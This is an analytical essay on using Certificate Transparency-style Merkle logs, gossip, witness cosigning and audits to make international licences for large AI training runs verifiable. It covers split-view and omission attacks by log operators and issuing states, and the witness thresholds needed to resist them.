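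The web's new logs can also delete entries for certificates that expired long ago. Chrome's test requires operators to keep each entry for at least 14 days after its certificate expires. A licence log should keep every entry indefinitely, because a model may stay in use for years after its training licence expires, and evidence that the licence was improperly issued may emerge just as late.

Feisty Duck objects that Merkle Tree Certificates add complexity, because the web will end up with two systems for issuing certificates. Licensing has no older system to keep running, so it would not have this problem. The states would still have to pay for the log, its copies and the staff who maintain them.

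If a provider checks only for an inclusion proof and the operator updates the tree quickly, D could obtain a proof and start its run within minutes, before anyone had read the licence. The states could therefore require a licence to spend some time in the log, say seven days, before a provider may act on it. This would also delay every properly approved run, but developers plan large runs well ahead and could apply a week earlier.

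### What P would check

Suppose the log has eight entries, and P still has the tree head with R₆ from ten days ago. When D presents L₆, P would take these steps in order and refuse the job if any of them failed:

1. Check that A's issuer is on the current list of recognised issuers and that its signature on L₆ is valid.
2. Compare the licence with the job. It must name D and P's data centre, be valid on the planned dates and allow the amount of computation that D has ordered. It must also fall within the limits that the agreement sets for A.
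3. Get the latest tree head directly from the log's operator. Check the operator's signature, check that the tree head is less than 24 hours old, and check that enough other states have countersigned it.
4. Ask for a consistency proof from six entries to eight, and check it against R₆ and R₈.
5. Check D's inclusion proof against R₈, using the copy of L₆ that D supplied.
6. Check that L₆ has been in the log for at least seven days.
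7. Check that nobody has withdrawn L₆.
8. Save the licence, the proofs and the tree head for later audits, and release the chips.

If the log had grown to eleven entries by the time P checked, D's proof would still lead to R₈, not the latest root. P could ask for a new proof, or check the old one against the signed tree head for eight entries and then ask for a consistency proof from eight to eleven.

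For step 6, P can use its own records instead of the date on the licence. L₆ is the sixth entry, and P's tree head from ten days ago covers six entries. Step 4 showed that those six have not changed, so L₆ must have been in the log for at least ten days. A provider without an old tree head could ask another state for one.

Step 7 needs a separate list of withdrawn licences, because nobody can delete a licence from the log. Merkle Tree Certificates use an entry's position in the log as the certificate's serial number, so an authority can revoke a certificate by number. The fifteen states could likewise publish a signed list of withdrawn numbers. P should keep checking it during the run, since a state might not discover a problem with a licence until after the run has started.

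L₆ passes all these checks, even though D never passed the required evaluation. But C and the other states have had at least a week to read the licence and ask A for the evidence.

### If the log is unreachable

Browsers stop enforcing CT when their list of approved logs is too old. Tong (2026) points out in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy* that Chrome and Firefox do so when the list is more than 70 days old. Bailey Basile of Apple replied that the limit for Apple devices is 60 days. It is sensible for a browser to stop, because an old list may omit newer logs, and the browser would then reject good websites that rely on them.

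If the log is down, P should refuse to start a new run. Refusing delays one customer, whereas accepting the licence unchecked could let a dangerous run use the chips. If P made exceptions during outages, A's government could help D by attacking the log.

Before turning D away, P could check the other states' copies of the log for a recent tree head with the required signatures. If no copy had one, P would wait and report the outage. P should not accept a phone call from A's issuer in place of the signed tree head.

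P could let a run already in progress continue for a fixed period, perhaps seven days, because it completed its checks before the run began. It could then pause the run if the log and its copies were still unavailable. To pass Chrome's test, operators need 99 per cent availability, which allows 7.2 hours of downtime a month. A licence log with the same availability would barely affect a schedule measured in weeks.

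The drawback of refusal is that anyone who could take down the log and all its copies could also stop new licensed runs in all fifteen states. Keeping the copies in several countries would make this harder but not impossible.

### Who would run the log

One international body could run a single log for all fifteen states. Everyone would know where to look, and A could not choose where to submit L₆. But the states would first have to agree on the body, fund it and choose a host country, whose government could put pressure on the body's staff.

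Alternatively, each state could run a log, and every licence would have to appear in at least two, as under the web's similar rule. No single operator could then stop licensing, but A could choose which two logs to use. It would probably pick its own and an ally's, and their operators might show L₆ to P while hiding it from everyone else.

Suppose three of the fifteen operators would help A in this way. If A could choose the logs, it would succeed every time. If the agreement assigned two logs at random, the chance that both were among those three would be 3/15 × 2/14, or about 3 per cent. The draw would have to depend on something outside A's control. If it depended on the licence's hash, for example, A could keep changing the licence's wording until the draw selected two of those three logs, which would take about 35 attempts on average.

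Requiring more logs would be simpler. If a licence had to be in eight of the fifteen, three dishonest operators would not be enough, and licensing could continue even if seven operators were offline or refused to cooperate. Requiring all fifteen would give every state a veto over every other state's licences.

The states could also follow Merkle Tree Certificates and have each issuer keep its own log. This again leaves A no choice of log, and the other states would know where its licences should be. But A would run the log that is supposed to expose it, so the other states would depend on the cosigners for protection. DeBlasio's 2025 presentation listed several possible rules for Chrome, including cosignatures from two outside mirrors, one outside mirror, or Google itself. If A could choose its own cosigners, it would again choose its allies, so the agreement would have to name the cosigners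 or require a majority.

For about 200 licences, a single log with copies in several states looks like the best arrangement. Requiring eight of the fifteen states to countersign each tree head would limit what A and a few allies could do, without giving any one state a veto. If the states could not agree on a host, they could apply the same rule to fifteen logs kept by the issuers. This would not require a new international body, but every state would have to follow fifteen logs instead of one.

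## What if the log shows different countries different histories?

An operator can keep two versions of the log, known as a split view, and pass every check on both as long as readers never compare tree heads. The operator could then convince provider P that developer D's licence is in the log while hiding the licence from the states that might object.

### Two logs under one key

Suppose the log has five entries and all readers hold the same root, R₅, when A's issuer submits L₆, D's improper licence. A's government has persuaded the log's operator to help. Assume for now that the other states don't countersign tree heads.

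The operator makes two copies of the log that differ in their sixth entry. The first copy has L₆, and the second has L₆′, a harmless licence that A has signed to fill the gap. The operator adds the next two licences, L₇ and L₈, to both copies and signs tree heads for each. It gives P the tree heads for the first copy and gives the other fourteen states those for the second.

| | What P receives | What the other fourteen states receive |
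|---|---|---|
| Sixth entry | L₆ | L₆′ |
| Root after six entries | R₆ | R₆′ |
| Root after eight entries | R₈ | R₈′ |
| Consistency proof from six to eight | h₁₋₄, h₅₋₆, h₇₋₈ | h₁₋₄, h₅₋₆′, h₇₋₈ |
| Result of the check | Both roots match | Both roots match |

D's inclusion proof produces the root R₈, so P accepts it. The seven-day waiting period passes without objection because nobody who might object has seen L₆. P's own tree head from ten days ago shows that L₆ has been in the log that long.

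Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) point out in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that someone who steals a log's signing key can show false logs to chosen readers without the legitimate operator knowing. They say that attacking a browser this way would take the keys of any one certificate authority and any two logs. With a single licence log, an attacker would need only the keys of one issuer and one operator.

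A split is hard to maintain, though. No consistency proof leads from R₈ to any tree that contains L₆′, so the operator can never rejoin the copies and must send P separate tree heads for as long as P uses the log. It must also prepare separate inclusion proofs for every later customer of P, because if an honest developer gave P a proof from the main copy, P would calculate the wrong root. A single message between the two groups of readers, whether accidental or deliberate, can expose the split.

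### Comparing tree heads

Gossip is the practice of readers exchanging the tree heads they have received. If P sends state C its tree head for eight entries and C has one for the same size, they only need to compare two 32-byte roots. R₈ and R₈′ differ, and both carry the operator's signature. An honest operator never signs two different roots for the same size, so the pair is evidence against the operator that anyone can check. It doesn't show that A's issuer did anything wrong.

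The sizes will often differ. Suppose C's latest tree head covers nine entries. If C keeps a full copy of the log, it can compute the root of the first eight entries in its copy and compare it with R₈. A reader without a copy would have to ask the operator for a consistency proof, which the operator can't produce. The operator might then claim a technical fault, so its failure to answer is grounds for suspicion but not proof.

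*Gossiping in CT*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force by Linus Nordberg and colleagues, describes several ways to gossip. Browsers could pass recent tree heads to the websites they visit, and the websites would pass them on to other visitors. Browsers could also send a website the logging promises they had received for it, so that its owner could spot an unfamiliar certificate and inform an auditor. Or a browser could report directly to an auditor it trusted on what it had seen. In 2015, Laurent Chuat and colleagues made a similar proposal, in which browsers' existing connections to websites would carry the messages.

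For licences, the simplest version is for P and the other states to exchange tree heads directly. Developers could also relay tree heads, since they deal with several providers. Relying on a trusted auditor is the riskiest choice, because P's natural auditor would be an agency of its own government in state B. If A had won B over, that agency could falsely assure P that nothing was wrong.

Nobody has standardised or deployed the gossip protocols for CT, and they become harder to run as the number of participants grows, according to *CTng*, a paper by Kong, James and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026. Browsers number in the billions, and a browser that reports the certificates it has seen also reveals which websites its user visits. An attacker who controls a victim's internet connection, such as a state that controls the national provider, can also block the messages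 that would expose the split. *Consistency-or-Die*, by Brorsson, Pagnin and colleagues, describes the underlying requirement as a channel that the log's operator cannot suppress.

Fifteen states and a few dozen providers would avoid most of these obstacles. With 30 providers, there would be 45 participants, or 990 pairs. A tree head and its signature take about 112 bytes, so if every pair exchanged them daily, the total would be about 220 kilobytes a day. A tree head doesn't reveal which licence P is checking, so privacy isn't an obstacle. The states could exchange tree heads through their existing embassies, encrypted links and regular meetings, none of which the log's operator controls.

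The remaining difficulties are timing and dishonest replies. Gossip exposes a split only when states exchange tree heads, and a weekly exchange might come six days after P has released the chips. P would therefore have to send its tree head to other states and wait for their replies before starting a run. If up to f states might lie, P should ask at least f + 1 of them, so that at least one reply is honest. P should treat a single conflicting tree head as a reason to stop, even if all the others match its own.

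*Signal and Ready to MINGLE* (Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul, 2026) proposes gossip for messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. The operators of these apps run directories of users' public keys, and a dishonest operator could give someone a false key for a friend to read their messages. A log of the keys exposes this only if everyone sees the same log. The app would therefore attach a short summary of the log to some of the user's messages before encrypting them. The operator can't tell which messages carry a summary, so it can't block only those. To keep showing two groups of users different logs, it would have to permanently block every message between them.

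In their prototype for Signal's Android app, each summary adds 119 bytes to a message. In their simulation of 12,000 users, 20 per cent took part and attached summaries to about 5 per cent of messages. Evidence of a targeted split view appeared within about five minutes. The protection is weaker for someone the operator has deceived since registration, because that user has no earlier summary to contradict the false log. Evidence then appears only when a message from the other group reaches them.

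The states can schedule an exchange of tree heads, so they don't need to rely on random encounters between thousands of users. As a backup, they could also attach the latest tree head to every official message between licensing authorities and providers. A new provider would be in the same position as a newly registered user, so it should get its first tree head from several states and not from the operator.

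### Asking witnesses to sign first

Gossip requires P to contact others. Witness cosigning avoids this because the log's operator collects the countersignatures that P looks for on a tree head in advance, from independent parties called witnesses. Syta and colleagues stress that P can check these signatures without contacting anyone, so an attacker who controls P's internet connection gains nothing by cutting P off from the other states. To make P accept a false tree head, the attacker must either obtain the keys of enough witnesses or submit the tree head to honest ones.

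Under *tlog witness*, a widely used specification, the log operator sends a witness the new tree head and a proof that it is consistent with the last one the witness signed. The witness must refuse to sign if the proof fails, or if the two tree heads have the same size but different roots.

Suppose state C acts as a witness and has signed the tree head with R₆′. The operator now wants its signature on R₈, the version with D's licence. C refuses because this requires a proof from R₆′ to R₈, and none exists. The specification also lets a witness keep a record of such a request if the operator's signature is valid, because the request may be evidence of misconduct. The operator's signature on R₈ is half of the proof that the log has split, and C can get the other half from its own copy of the log. The operator therefore risks exposing the split each time it asks an honest witness to sign the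 wrong version.

Syta and colleagues' system, CoSi, makes this practical with thousands of witnesses. The witnesses are connected in a tree, and each combines its own signature with those from the witnesses below it before passing the result up. The final signature is typically under 100 bytes, however many have signed. In tests, CoSi collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds, with a simulated network delay of 200 milliseconds per round trip. Adding it to a CT log server took a 315-line code change. The fifteen states would not need CoSi because, by the same paper's estimate, separate signatures work with tens of witnesses and perhaps a few hundred. Fifteen signatures of 64 bytes each would add 960 bytes to a tree head.

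A witness does not normally read the entries. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness to a log of device software, for example, cannot determine whether the software is legitimate. So the operator could get all fifteen states' witness machines to sign R₈ and show that tree head to P, while officials in the same states read a copy of the log that contains L₆′. If the officials accepted unsigned tree heads, the operator could do this without any corrupt witness. Officials who read the log must therefore demand the same signatures as P.

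The states could also sign a tree head only after downloading every new licence and recomputing the root themselves. This would be a lot of work for a witness to dozens of large logs, but it is easy for about 200 licences. Every honest state that had signed R₈ would then have a copy of L₆.

Signatures also do not guarantee that a reader's copy is up to date. Sigsum's *2021 08 31 checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021), a design note from a free-software project for transparency logs, describes an attacker who cannot split the log but controls all of a reader's data sources. The attacker keeps sending old data to delay the reader's discovery of a bad entry. The operator could do this to C by sending it the five-entry tree head every day, as if no new licences had arrived. Witnesses that put the time in their signatures would limit the deception, because no honest witness would sign the five-entry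 tree head again after signing a larger one. C should treat a tree head as out of date and ask the other states for a later one if its newest signatures are more than 24 hours old.

### How many signatures are enough

Let n be the number of witnesses, k the number of signatures that readers require, and f the number of corrupt witnesses. To split the log, the operator needs k signatures on each of two conflicting tree heads, or 2k in total. An honest witness signs at most one of the two, while a corrupt witness can sign both. The most signatures the operator can collect is therefore

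(n − f) + 2f = n + f

A split is possible when n + f is at least 2k, which means

f ≥ 2k − n

Witnesses can also stop the log by refusing to sign. If n − k + 1 of them refuse, only k − 1 are left, one too few. For fifteen witnesses this gives:

| Signatures required | Corrupt witnesses needed to split the log | Refusals needed to stop the log |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 11 | 7 | 5 |

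Each additional required signature raises the second column by two and lowers the third by one.

A simple majority of eight signatures from fifteen witnesses does not prevent a split view if even one witness is corrupt. The operator can show one version of the log to seven honest witnesses and another version to the other seven. The corrupt witness signs both, so each version has eight signatures. In the running example, state A is corrupt from the start and could be that witness. Requiring eight signatures would still prevent A and a few allies from approving a tree head on their own, but the single log with copies in several states needs a higher threshold to prevent split views.

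Dahlberg (2025) suggested accepting tree heads from one of Sigsum's logs if 8 out of 15 witness devices had signed them. On the project's mailing list in January 2025, Niels Möller pointed out that an attacker who controlled the log and one device could then show different users different histories. He still thought the rule was a reasonable starting point, because all the devices received their software updates from the same source. An attacker who got in through an update could probably take over all fifteen as easily as one, and no threshold would help against that.

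With fifteen states as witnesses, the sensible thresholds are ten and eleven signatures. Under either rule, no four states can split the log or stop it. No rule for fifteen witnesses can prevent both if five states misbehave. Syta and colleagues cite the general result that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to agree reliably when f of them may behave arbitrarily, so tolerating five would take sixteen members.

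The argument for requiring eleven is that a split log, which lets a dangerous run go ahead unseen, does more harm than a stopped log, which delays runs. But requiring eleven would also let any five states hold up every licensed run in the other ten, and they might use that power in disputes unrelated to safety.

If states read the licences before signing, a split is harder to hide. Suppose each version needs ten signatures and five states are corrupt. The operator can still produce two versions, each signed by the five corrupt states and five honest ones, but five honest states will have read L₆ and can question it. The operator can choose which five, so it would presumably hide L₆ from the states that know most about D. To hide it from every honest state, the operator would need ten corrupt states to sign P's version.

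### Witnesses that are not independent

The formula assumes that witnesses are independent, but the 15 devices discussed on Sigsum's mailing list were not. They are ArmoredWitness devices, small computers that Google's TrustFabric team designed and placed with custodians around the world. Anyone can inspect the hardware and software, and the software updates are recorded in a separate log. Transparency.dev counts the whole network as one "reputational unit" because TrustFabric operates it. The 15 signatures therefore show that the log looked the same from 15 places, but they all depend on one organisation's software.

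In the same discussion, Simon Josefsson, who was preparing a release of the GNU inetutils software, thought 15 keys would make his release notes unreadable. He proposed using 5 of the devices and requiring signatures from any 3 of them. By the formula, one corrupt device would be enough to split the log under that rule too, since 2 × 3 − 5 = 1.

It is unclear whether the network still runs. In April 2026, Google's page on its witnesses did not list the ArmoredWitness devices. It listed one witness for development and one for staging, the last trial stage before full use, while Google was still preparing a production witness. In June 2026, IPng, a small independent operator of CT logs, had two trial witnesses running and was building a production one.

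Sigsum has a set of rules for production use that relies on three witnesses, run by the companies Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, acknowledges that all three companies have the same parent and hopes to add more independent witnesses later. The web's experience with witnesses so far thus involves few organisations and no group whose members have opposing interests.

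States would have such interests, but they also form blocs. Suppose five of the fifteen belong to an alliance and vote together. If the log requires ten signatures, the alliance can split the log but cannot stop it. Raising the requirement to eleven prevents the split but lets the alliance stop the log by refusing to sign. No threshold prevents both, and a bloc of seven could split or stop the log at either threshold.

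The states could instead count blocs. Suppose that all fifteen belong to three blocs of five and each bloc acts as one, so there are effectively three witnesses. If readers require signatures from two of the three, one corrupt bloc can split the log, and if they require all three, one bloc can stop it. Tolerating one bad group requires at least four independent groups, with signatures from three of them. The rule that P applies could easily account for groups, since Syta and colleagues' design lets a reader choose how to weight or group witnesses. Agreeing on who belongs to which bloc would be much harder, because alliances shift and governments may deny that they coordinate.

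Adding witnesses that are not states may be easier. Six more, such as universities or technical bodies, would bring the total to 21. If readers required 14 signatures, splitting the log would take seven corrupt witnesses and stopping it would take eight refusals, so a bloc of five states could do neither. This helps only if the additional witnesses can refuse a request from their host government. A university that its government can compel to sign just gives that government a second signature.

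These witnesses should also not all run the same software from one supplier. Otherwise the states would recreate the problem Möller noticed, in which a single malicious update gives an attacker every key.

### Comparing before signing

CTng, the system that Kong and colleagues describe, combines gossip with cosigning. It gives the job to CT's monitors, the organisations that already read the logs in search of bad certificates. In each period, the monitors handle each log as follows:

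1. The log's operator sends its new tree head and all new entries to every monitor.
2. A monitor that receives a valid tree head immediately forwards it to the other monitors.
3. The monitor then waits long enough for a conflicting tree head to reach it from any honest monitor. It also checks that the entries produce the signed root.
4. If a conflicting tree head arrives, the two together prove that the operator has misbehaved, and the monitors reject that log's update. If none arrives, the monitor signs.
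5. Once f + 1 monitors have signed, browsers accept the tree head, because at least one of the signers must be honest.

The procedure also covers an operator that sends nothing. A monitor that receives no tree head by the deadline signs an accusation, and f + 1 accusations count as proof that the operator is at fault.

CTng needs only 2f + 1 monitors to tolerate f corrupt ones. With fifteen states, it could therefore tolerate seven corrupt ones while requiring eight signatures. Under ordinary witness cosigning, a single corrupt state could defeat the same eight-signature requirement. The difference comes from CTng's waiting period. Suppose one honest state receives R₈ and another receives R₈′. Each forwards what it has before signing, so whichever gets its tree head later will see the conflict before its wait is over and will not sign.

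This works only if messages between honest monitors arrive on time. Kong and colleagues assume a known limit on the delay, roughly synchronised clocks, and enough connections that the corrupt monitors can't cut the honest ones off from each other. If an attacker could hold up messages for longer than the limit, two honest monitors might sign conflicting tree heads. The limit has to be short on the web, but the states could set a longer one. If they allowed twelve hours for delivery and had direct links to each other, the wait would be 24 hours, well within the seven days before P may act on a licence.

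Kong and colleagues tested a prototype with up to 32 monitors and eight logs, which together received 400,000 certificates an hour, about as many as the whole web was issuing. In the basic setting, all honest monitors had a jointly signed tree head within 33 seconds. Increasing the number of monitors from 8 to 32 made no noticeable difference. With the system set to tolerate eight faulty monitors among the 32, the process took 67 seconds. An optional method, in which the operator sends each monitor only part of the data, reduced that to 35 seconds.

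A licence log would carry a tiny fraction of that load, so speed would not be a problem. The test is weaker evidence of reliability between governments, because it used synthetic data on virtual machines. The researchers list trials over real distances and a complete formal proof of security as future work.

The states could still require ten signatures and also compare tree heads before signing. An attacker with fewer than five corrupt states could then not split the log, even by delaying messages. An attacker with five to nine would also have to disrupt communication between the honest states. Six refusals would still stop the log. This combination looks better than either method alone, but it would delay each tree head by a day and require a dependable link between every pair of states.

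### When web logs have failed

Brorsson and colleagues report that people have detected a number of split views in the web's CT logs. There may have been others, since a successful split view leaves no record.

The best-documented failures are accidents. In mid-2021, one flipped bit corrupted DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log, so its entries no longer produced the root DigiCert had signed. Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service, found the fault by recomputing the root from the entries. In 2025, a software bug put wrong data into two entries of one of IPng's new logs. IPng retired that log on 8 September, about two weeks after launching the series it belonged to, and started a replacement.

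In both cases the operator could not simply correct the mistake. Once it has signed a root, readers can't tell from the hashes whether a change to that root is an honest repair or tampering. The states would therefore need to agree in advance on how to retire a damaged licence log. Otherwise A and a friendly operator could stage an accident and leave L₆ out of the replacement. The safest rule would be to freeze the old log, collect every state's copy, and enter in the new log every validly signed licence found in any copy.

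In another incident, in August 2025, some monitors could not reach Google's Argon logs, although the logs were working correctly. Unusually heavy traffic had triggered Google's protection against attacks, which also blocked some legitimate monitors. The monitors' operators reported the problem, and Hutchinson (2025), in *Unable to monitor Google Argon*, confirmed the cause on Google's behalf. Others could still read the logs in the meantime.

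For a licence log, such a fault would reduce the time states have to read a licence. If C were locked out for six of the seven days, it would have one day left to read L₆ and ask A for the evidence. Copies of the log in other states would help if C knew where to find them. The agreement could also pause the seven-day period while several states, say five, report that they cannot read the log. If one report were enough, any state could delay every new licence by claiming an outage.

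## What can an audit prove, and whom can it blame?

Gossip and witnesses keep all readers on the same version of the log, but neither detects a licence that a provider has accepted but that is missing from every version. An auditor looks for such licences by taking the licences and promises that providers hold and checking them against the log. An audit can also produce evidence of who was at fault, depending on what the provider hands over.

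### When an operator breaks its promise

Suppose the states had copied the web's present rule and let provider P accept a logging promise in place of an inclusion proof. State A's issuer submits L₆, developer D's improper licence, at noon on 1 March. The log's operator signs a promise to add it within 24 hours but never does. P finds the promise valid and starts D's run. State C reads every entry and compares tree heads with the other states, but finds nothing wrong because all the states see the same log, which lacks L₆. Kong and colleagues call this an omission attack.

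The operator has left evidence, however. To prove the breach, an auditor needs:

1. L₆ and the operator's signed promise, which includes the time of submission.
2. A tree head that the operator signed after noon on 2 March.
3. All the entries behind that tree head.

The auditor hashes the entries, confirms that they produce the signed root, and looks for L₆ among them. If L₆ is missing, the operator has signed two contradictory statements, and anyone with the same files can repeat the check. Laurie wrote in a draft of the CT standard that such misbehaviour can be "efficiently detected and proved to the world at large". Hicks cites Chase and Meiklejohn's proof that evidence can implicate an operator that breaks its promise, and that nobody can frame an honest one.

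On the web, an auditor would usually ask the operator for an inclusion proof instead of downloading hundreds of millions of entries, but an operator's failure to answer is not proof of misconduct. With only about 200 licences, the auditor can always download and check every entry.

Late entries leave similar evidence. In October 2024, Sectigo's Sabre 2025h1 log was adding entries about 28 hours after accepting them, exceeding the typical limit of 24 hours. Ayer (2024), in *Sabre 2025h1 MMD violation*, showed this by comparing the time recorded in an entry with the time on a signed tree head. An overloaded database caused the delay, and Sectigo learned of the problem from Ayer's message. It closed the log to new entries for about a day and a half.

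The rules don't always settle what counts as proof. Ayer (2026), in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, reported entries in another log whose recorded times implied a missed deadline. The operator replied that it had never returned promises for those entries, and Chrome's rule covers only certificates for which an operator has issued a promise. Ayer argued that an operator who signs a tree head over an entry with a recorded time also vouches that a promise exists. Otherwise, he said, an operator could help a certificate authority backdate certificates, and nobody would obtain the signatures needed to prove it. Philippe Boneff agreed that the tree head commits the operator to the entries, but not that the same reasoning applies to their times. He added that some newer logs add an entry before they issue the promise, so a missing entry there would be more like an outage than a missed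 deadline. Chrome's log policy limits the delay for these newer logs to one minute.

The states could avoid this argument by listing in their agreement which signed records prove a breach. They could also avoid omissions by requiring P to wait for an inclusion proof. They would still need audits, because P's proof might come from a version of the log that only P has seen, or P might have skipped the check.

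### How Chrome audits promises

*SoK: SCT Auditing in Certificate Transparency* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022) points out that only browsers reliably see promises in use. Chrome hides users' browsing from the logs' operators by sending a sample of promises to Google, which checks them against its own copies of the logs. Stark and Thompson (*Opt-in SCT Auditing*, 2020) designed the first version for users who had agreed to share extra data. DeBlasio (*Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, 2021) announced plans to extend it to everyone who had not switched off Safe Browsing, Chrome's protection against dangerous websites.

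The data Chrome sends depends on the user's Safe Browsing setting, as DeBlasio explained in 2023 in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*, an online discussion Wang started in 2022. With Safe Browsing off, Chrome audits nothing. With the enhanced setting, it uploads the sampled certificate, its promises and the website's name. With the default setting, it first sends part of the entry's hash, and Google returns the rest of every logged hash that begins the same way. Chrome uploads the certificate only if the entry's hash is missing from that list and Google should have known about it. With this setting, Google therefore usually learns only that the user saw one of a group of certificates.

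Chrome's audit sample is small. Lehmkuhl (2024) asked the Chrome team about it in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, and Chris Thompson confirmed a rate of 1 in 10,000. Under the default setting, Chrome skips a list of 1,024 common promises and never uploads more than three certificates from one user. Thompson expected most users to make few audits or none.

Lehmkuhl also found a weakness in the privacy protection. Most visits go to popular websites, so Google can often disregard most of a group. He calculated that two likely candidates would typically remain. DeBlasio acknowledged the oversight but considered the loss of privacy small at such a low sampling rate.

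A determined attacker can also avoid detection. Stark and Thompson note that an attacker could learn which users send reports and spare them, or block the reports while a victim is on a network the attacker controls. The first version didn't resend failed reports. *Retrying and persisting SCT audit reports* (Thompson, 2020) describes a plan to do so. Tom Ritter objected in 2021 that Chrome's proposed 12-byte hashes were too short, because an attacker could keep generating promises until one had the same shortened hash as a logged entry. DeBlasio expected to lengthen the hashes.

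In his exchange with Lehmkuhl, DeBlasio concluded that the auditor "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack" but works well for finding accidental failures. The auditor did detect Sabre's delay, and it is only one of Google's sources. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a separate monitor that checks the logs continuously, with engineers who aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours.

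Privacy would be easier to protect with licences than with web certificates. Meiklejohn and colleagues find that a browser with full copies of the logs could check promises in perfect privacy, but that billions of entries make this impractical. P could store all 200 licences, if the states let providers read them, and check each new one without contacting anyone. P would still have to report a missing licence, and if it sampled as Chrome does, it might never check whether that licence was logged.

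### Why sampling fails for a single licence

Treitz and his co-author Robert Künnemann give the chance that sampling detects an attack. If the auditor checks each use of a bad certificate with probability p, independently, and there are n uses, the chance of checking at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that the auditor misses every bad use. For p = 0.01 and n = 100, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the auditor catches at least one bad use about 63 per cent of the time.

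| Share of uses audited | 1 bad use | 100 bad uses | 10,000 bad uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sampling can therefore detect mass attacks. If an attack on the scale of DigiNotar's reached 300,000 users once each, Chrome's sampling rate would produce about 30 reports, provided the attacker didn't block them.

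D, by contrast, uses its covert licence once, at one provider, so n = 1 and the chance of detection is p. Even if the states audited half of all licences, they would have a 50% chance of missing D's. Providers would therefore have to submit every licence they accept. For about 200 licences, this takes almost no computing or bandwidth, although developers may object to showing the contents to more readers.

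P should send the licence, its inclusion proof and the tree head to several states besides A and its own state B, so that no single auditor can suppress the case. This rule raises p to 1 only for providers that obey it. A provider helping D submits nothing, so the states would need another way to learn that a run was under way, such as inspecting the data centre.

### What accountability means in the proofs

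Treitz and Künnemann (September 2026) worked out which parties can be correctly blamed using CT, auditing and gossip. They described each system as a set of rules and analysed it with Tamarin, a program that either proves a security property for every run of a protocol or finds an attack. The attacker in their model controls the network and can corrupt certificate authorities, log operators and monitors, but can't break a signature or a hash. The model allows any number of participants.

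They begin with the requirement that a browser accepts a certificate only if its contents are true. None of the systems can guarantee this, because a corrupt authority can always sign a false certificate. The next best thing is accountability, which means that whenever the requirement fails, the evidence identifies everyone whose misconduct caused the failure and nobody else. Four of the conditions that the researchers check are:

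- **Sufficiency:** the parties blamed could have caused the evidence against them without help from anyone else.
- **Verifiability:** the evidence blames somebody if, and only if, the requirement has failed.
- **Minimality:** the blame doesn't extend to parties whose help was unnecessary.
- **Uniqueness:** the attacker really does control every party blamed.

Earlier definitions were weaker. According to Treitz and Künnemann, a 2024 analysis by Wrótniak and colleagues guarantees at most that some responsible party can be identified, so accomplices could escape blame.

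The researchers also ask whether each system can identify an operator that hides an entry:

| System | Who must be honest for a false certificate to lead to the right authority | Can it identify an operator that hides an entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates without CT | An outside validator who checks the certificates | Not applicable |
| Plain CT | The monitor and the log operators | No |
| CT with auditing | The monitor | Yes, with an honest monitor |
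| CT with auditing and signed receipts | None of the authorities, operators or monitors | Yes |
| CT with gossip | The monitor and the log operators | Yes, with an honest monitor |

Plain CT fails without honest operators because dishonest ones can omit certificates. In an attack found with Tamarin, a corrupt authority issues a false certificate and a corrupt operator hides it from an honest monitor. Requiring promises from two operators is only a partial defence, because the authority chooses the two. If a browser accepts seven operators, at least six must be honest to rule out a dishonest pair.

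Auditing closes this gap because the browser gives the monitor the certificate, whatever the log contains. The certificate includes the authority's signature and the operators' promises, so one submission can provide evidence against both.

The guarantee applies only to certificates that someone audits, and in Chrome very few are audited. The model assumes that inclusion and consistency proofs work, and it leaves out the withdrawal of certificates. It also assumes that website owners tell the monitor which certificates are false. For licences, D would have to do this, and it has no reason to complain. The results therefore apply to licences only if another state can find out whether D met the conditions.

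### Why gossip can't convict the issuer

Auditing and gossip can both catch a dishonest operator, but gossip does less well because it can leave the authority's role undetermined. Tamarin found an attack in which an operator shows a browser a tree that contains a certificate, then shows the monitor a tree without it. The browser passes its tree head to the monitor, which discovers that the two trees are inconsistent. The monitor correctly blames the operator, but it has never seen the certificate, which may be genuine, so it can't tell whether the authority did anything wrong.

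Treitz and Künnemann draw from this the general principle that "what data the protocol makes transparent determines who can be held accountable". In D's case, the conflicting tree heads, with roots R₈ and R₈′, are signed by the operator but not by A. To prove A's issuer at fault, somebody must produce L₆ signed by A. P should therefore send other states the licence as well as the tree head.

The same principle affects what the log should store. Treitz and Künnemann warn that if entries leave out what the authority signed, an operator may be able to accuse an authority falsely. For example, if the licence log held only unsigned summaries, its operator could invent one and attribute it to A. The design by Benjamin and colleagues has unsigned entries but avoids this problem because each authority signs the tree head of its own log. In a shared log, each entry would need the issuer's signature,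 or at least a hash against which the signed licence could be checked if someone produced it later.

An attacker could also mislead an auditor by replaying an honest operator's earlier reply, making it look as though the operator had left out a newer entry. The model rules this out by assuming a secure connection to the log. For licences, the auditor's second item, a signed tree head from after the deadline, would also prevent it.

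### Receipts for the monitors

Auditing still depends on an honest monitor. A corrupt monitor can receive a false certificate and do nothing about it, and nobody else can tell whether it ignored the certificate or never received it.

Treitz and Künnemann sketch a remedy in which the monitor confirms that it has seen a particular state of the log by giving the browser a signed receipt. The browser can require the receipt before proceeding, and can later pass it to the website's owner, who can use it to show that the monitor had the information and stayed silent. With this addition, they used Tamarin to prove that the evidence identifies the culprits even if authorities, operators and monitors are all corruptible. The researchers stress that receipts are not a published proposal and that they have not worked out the details.

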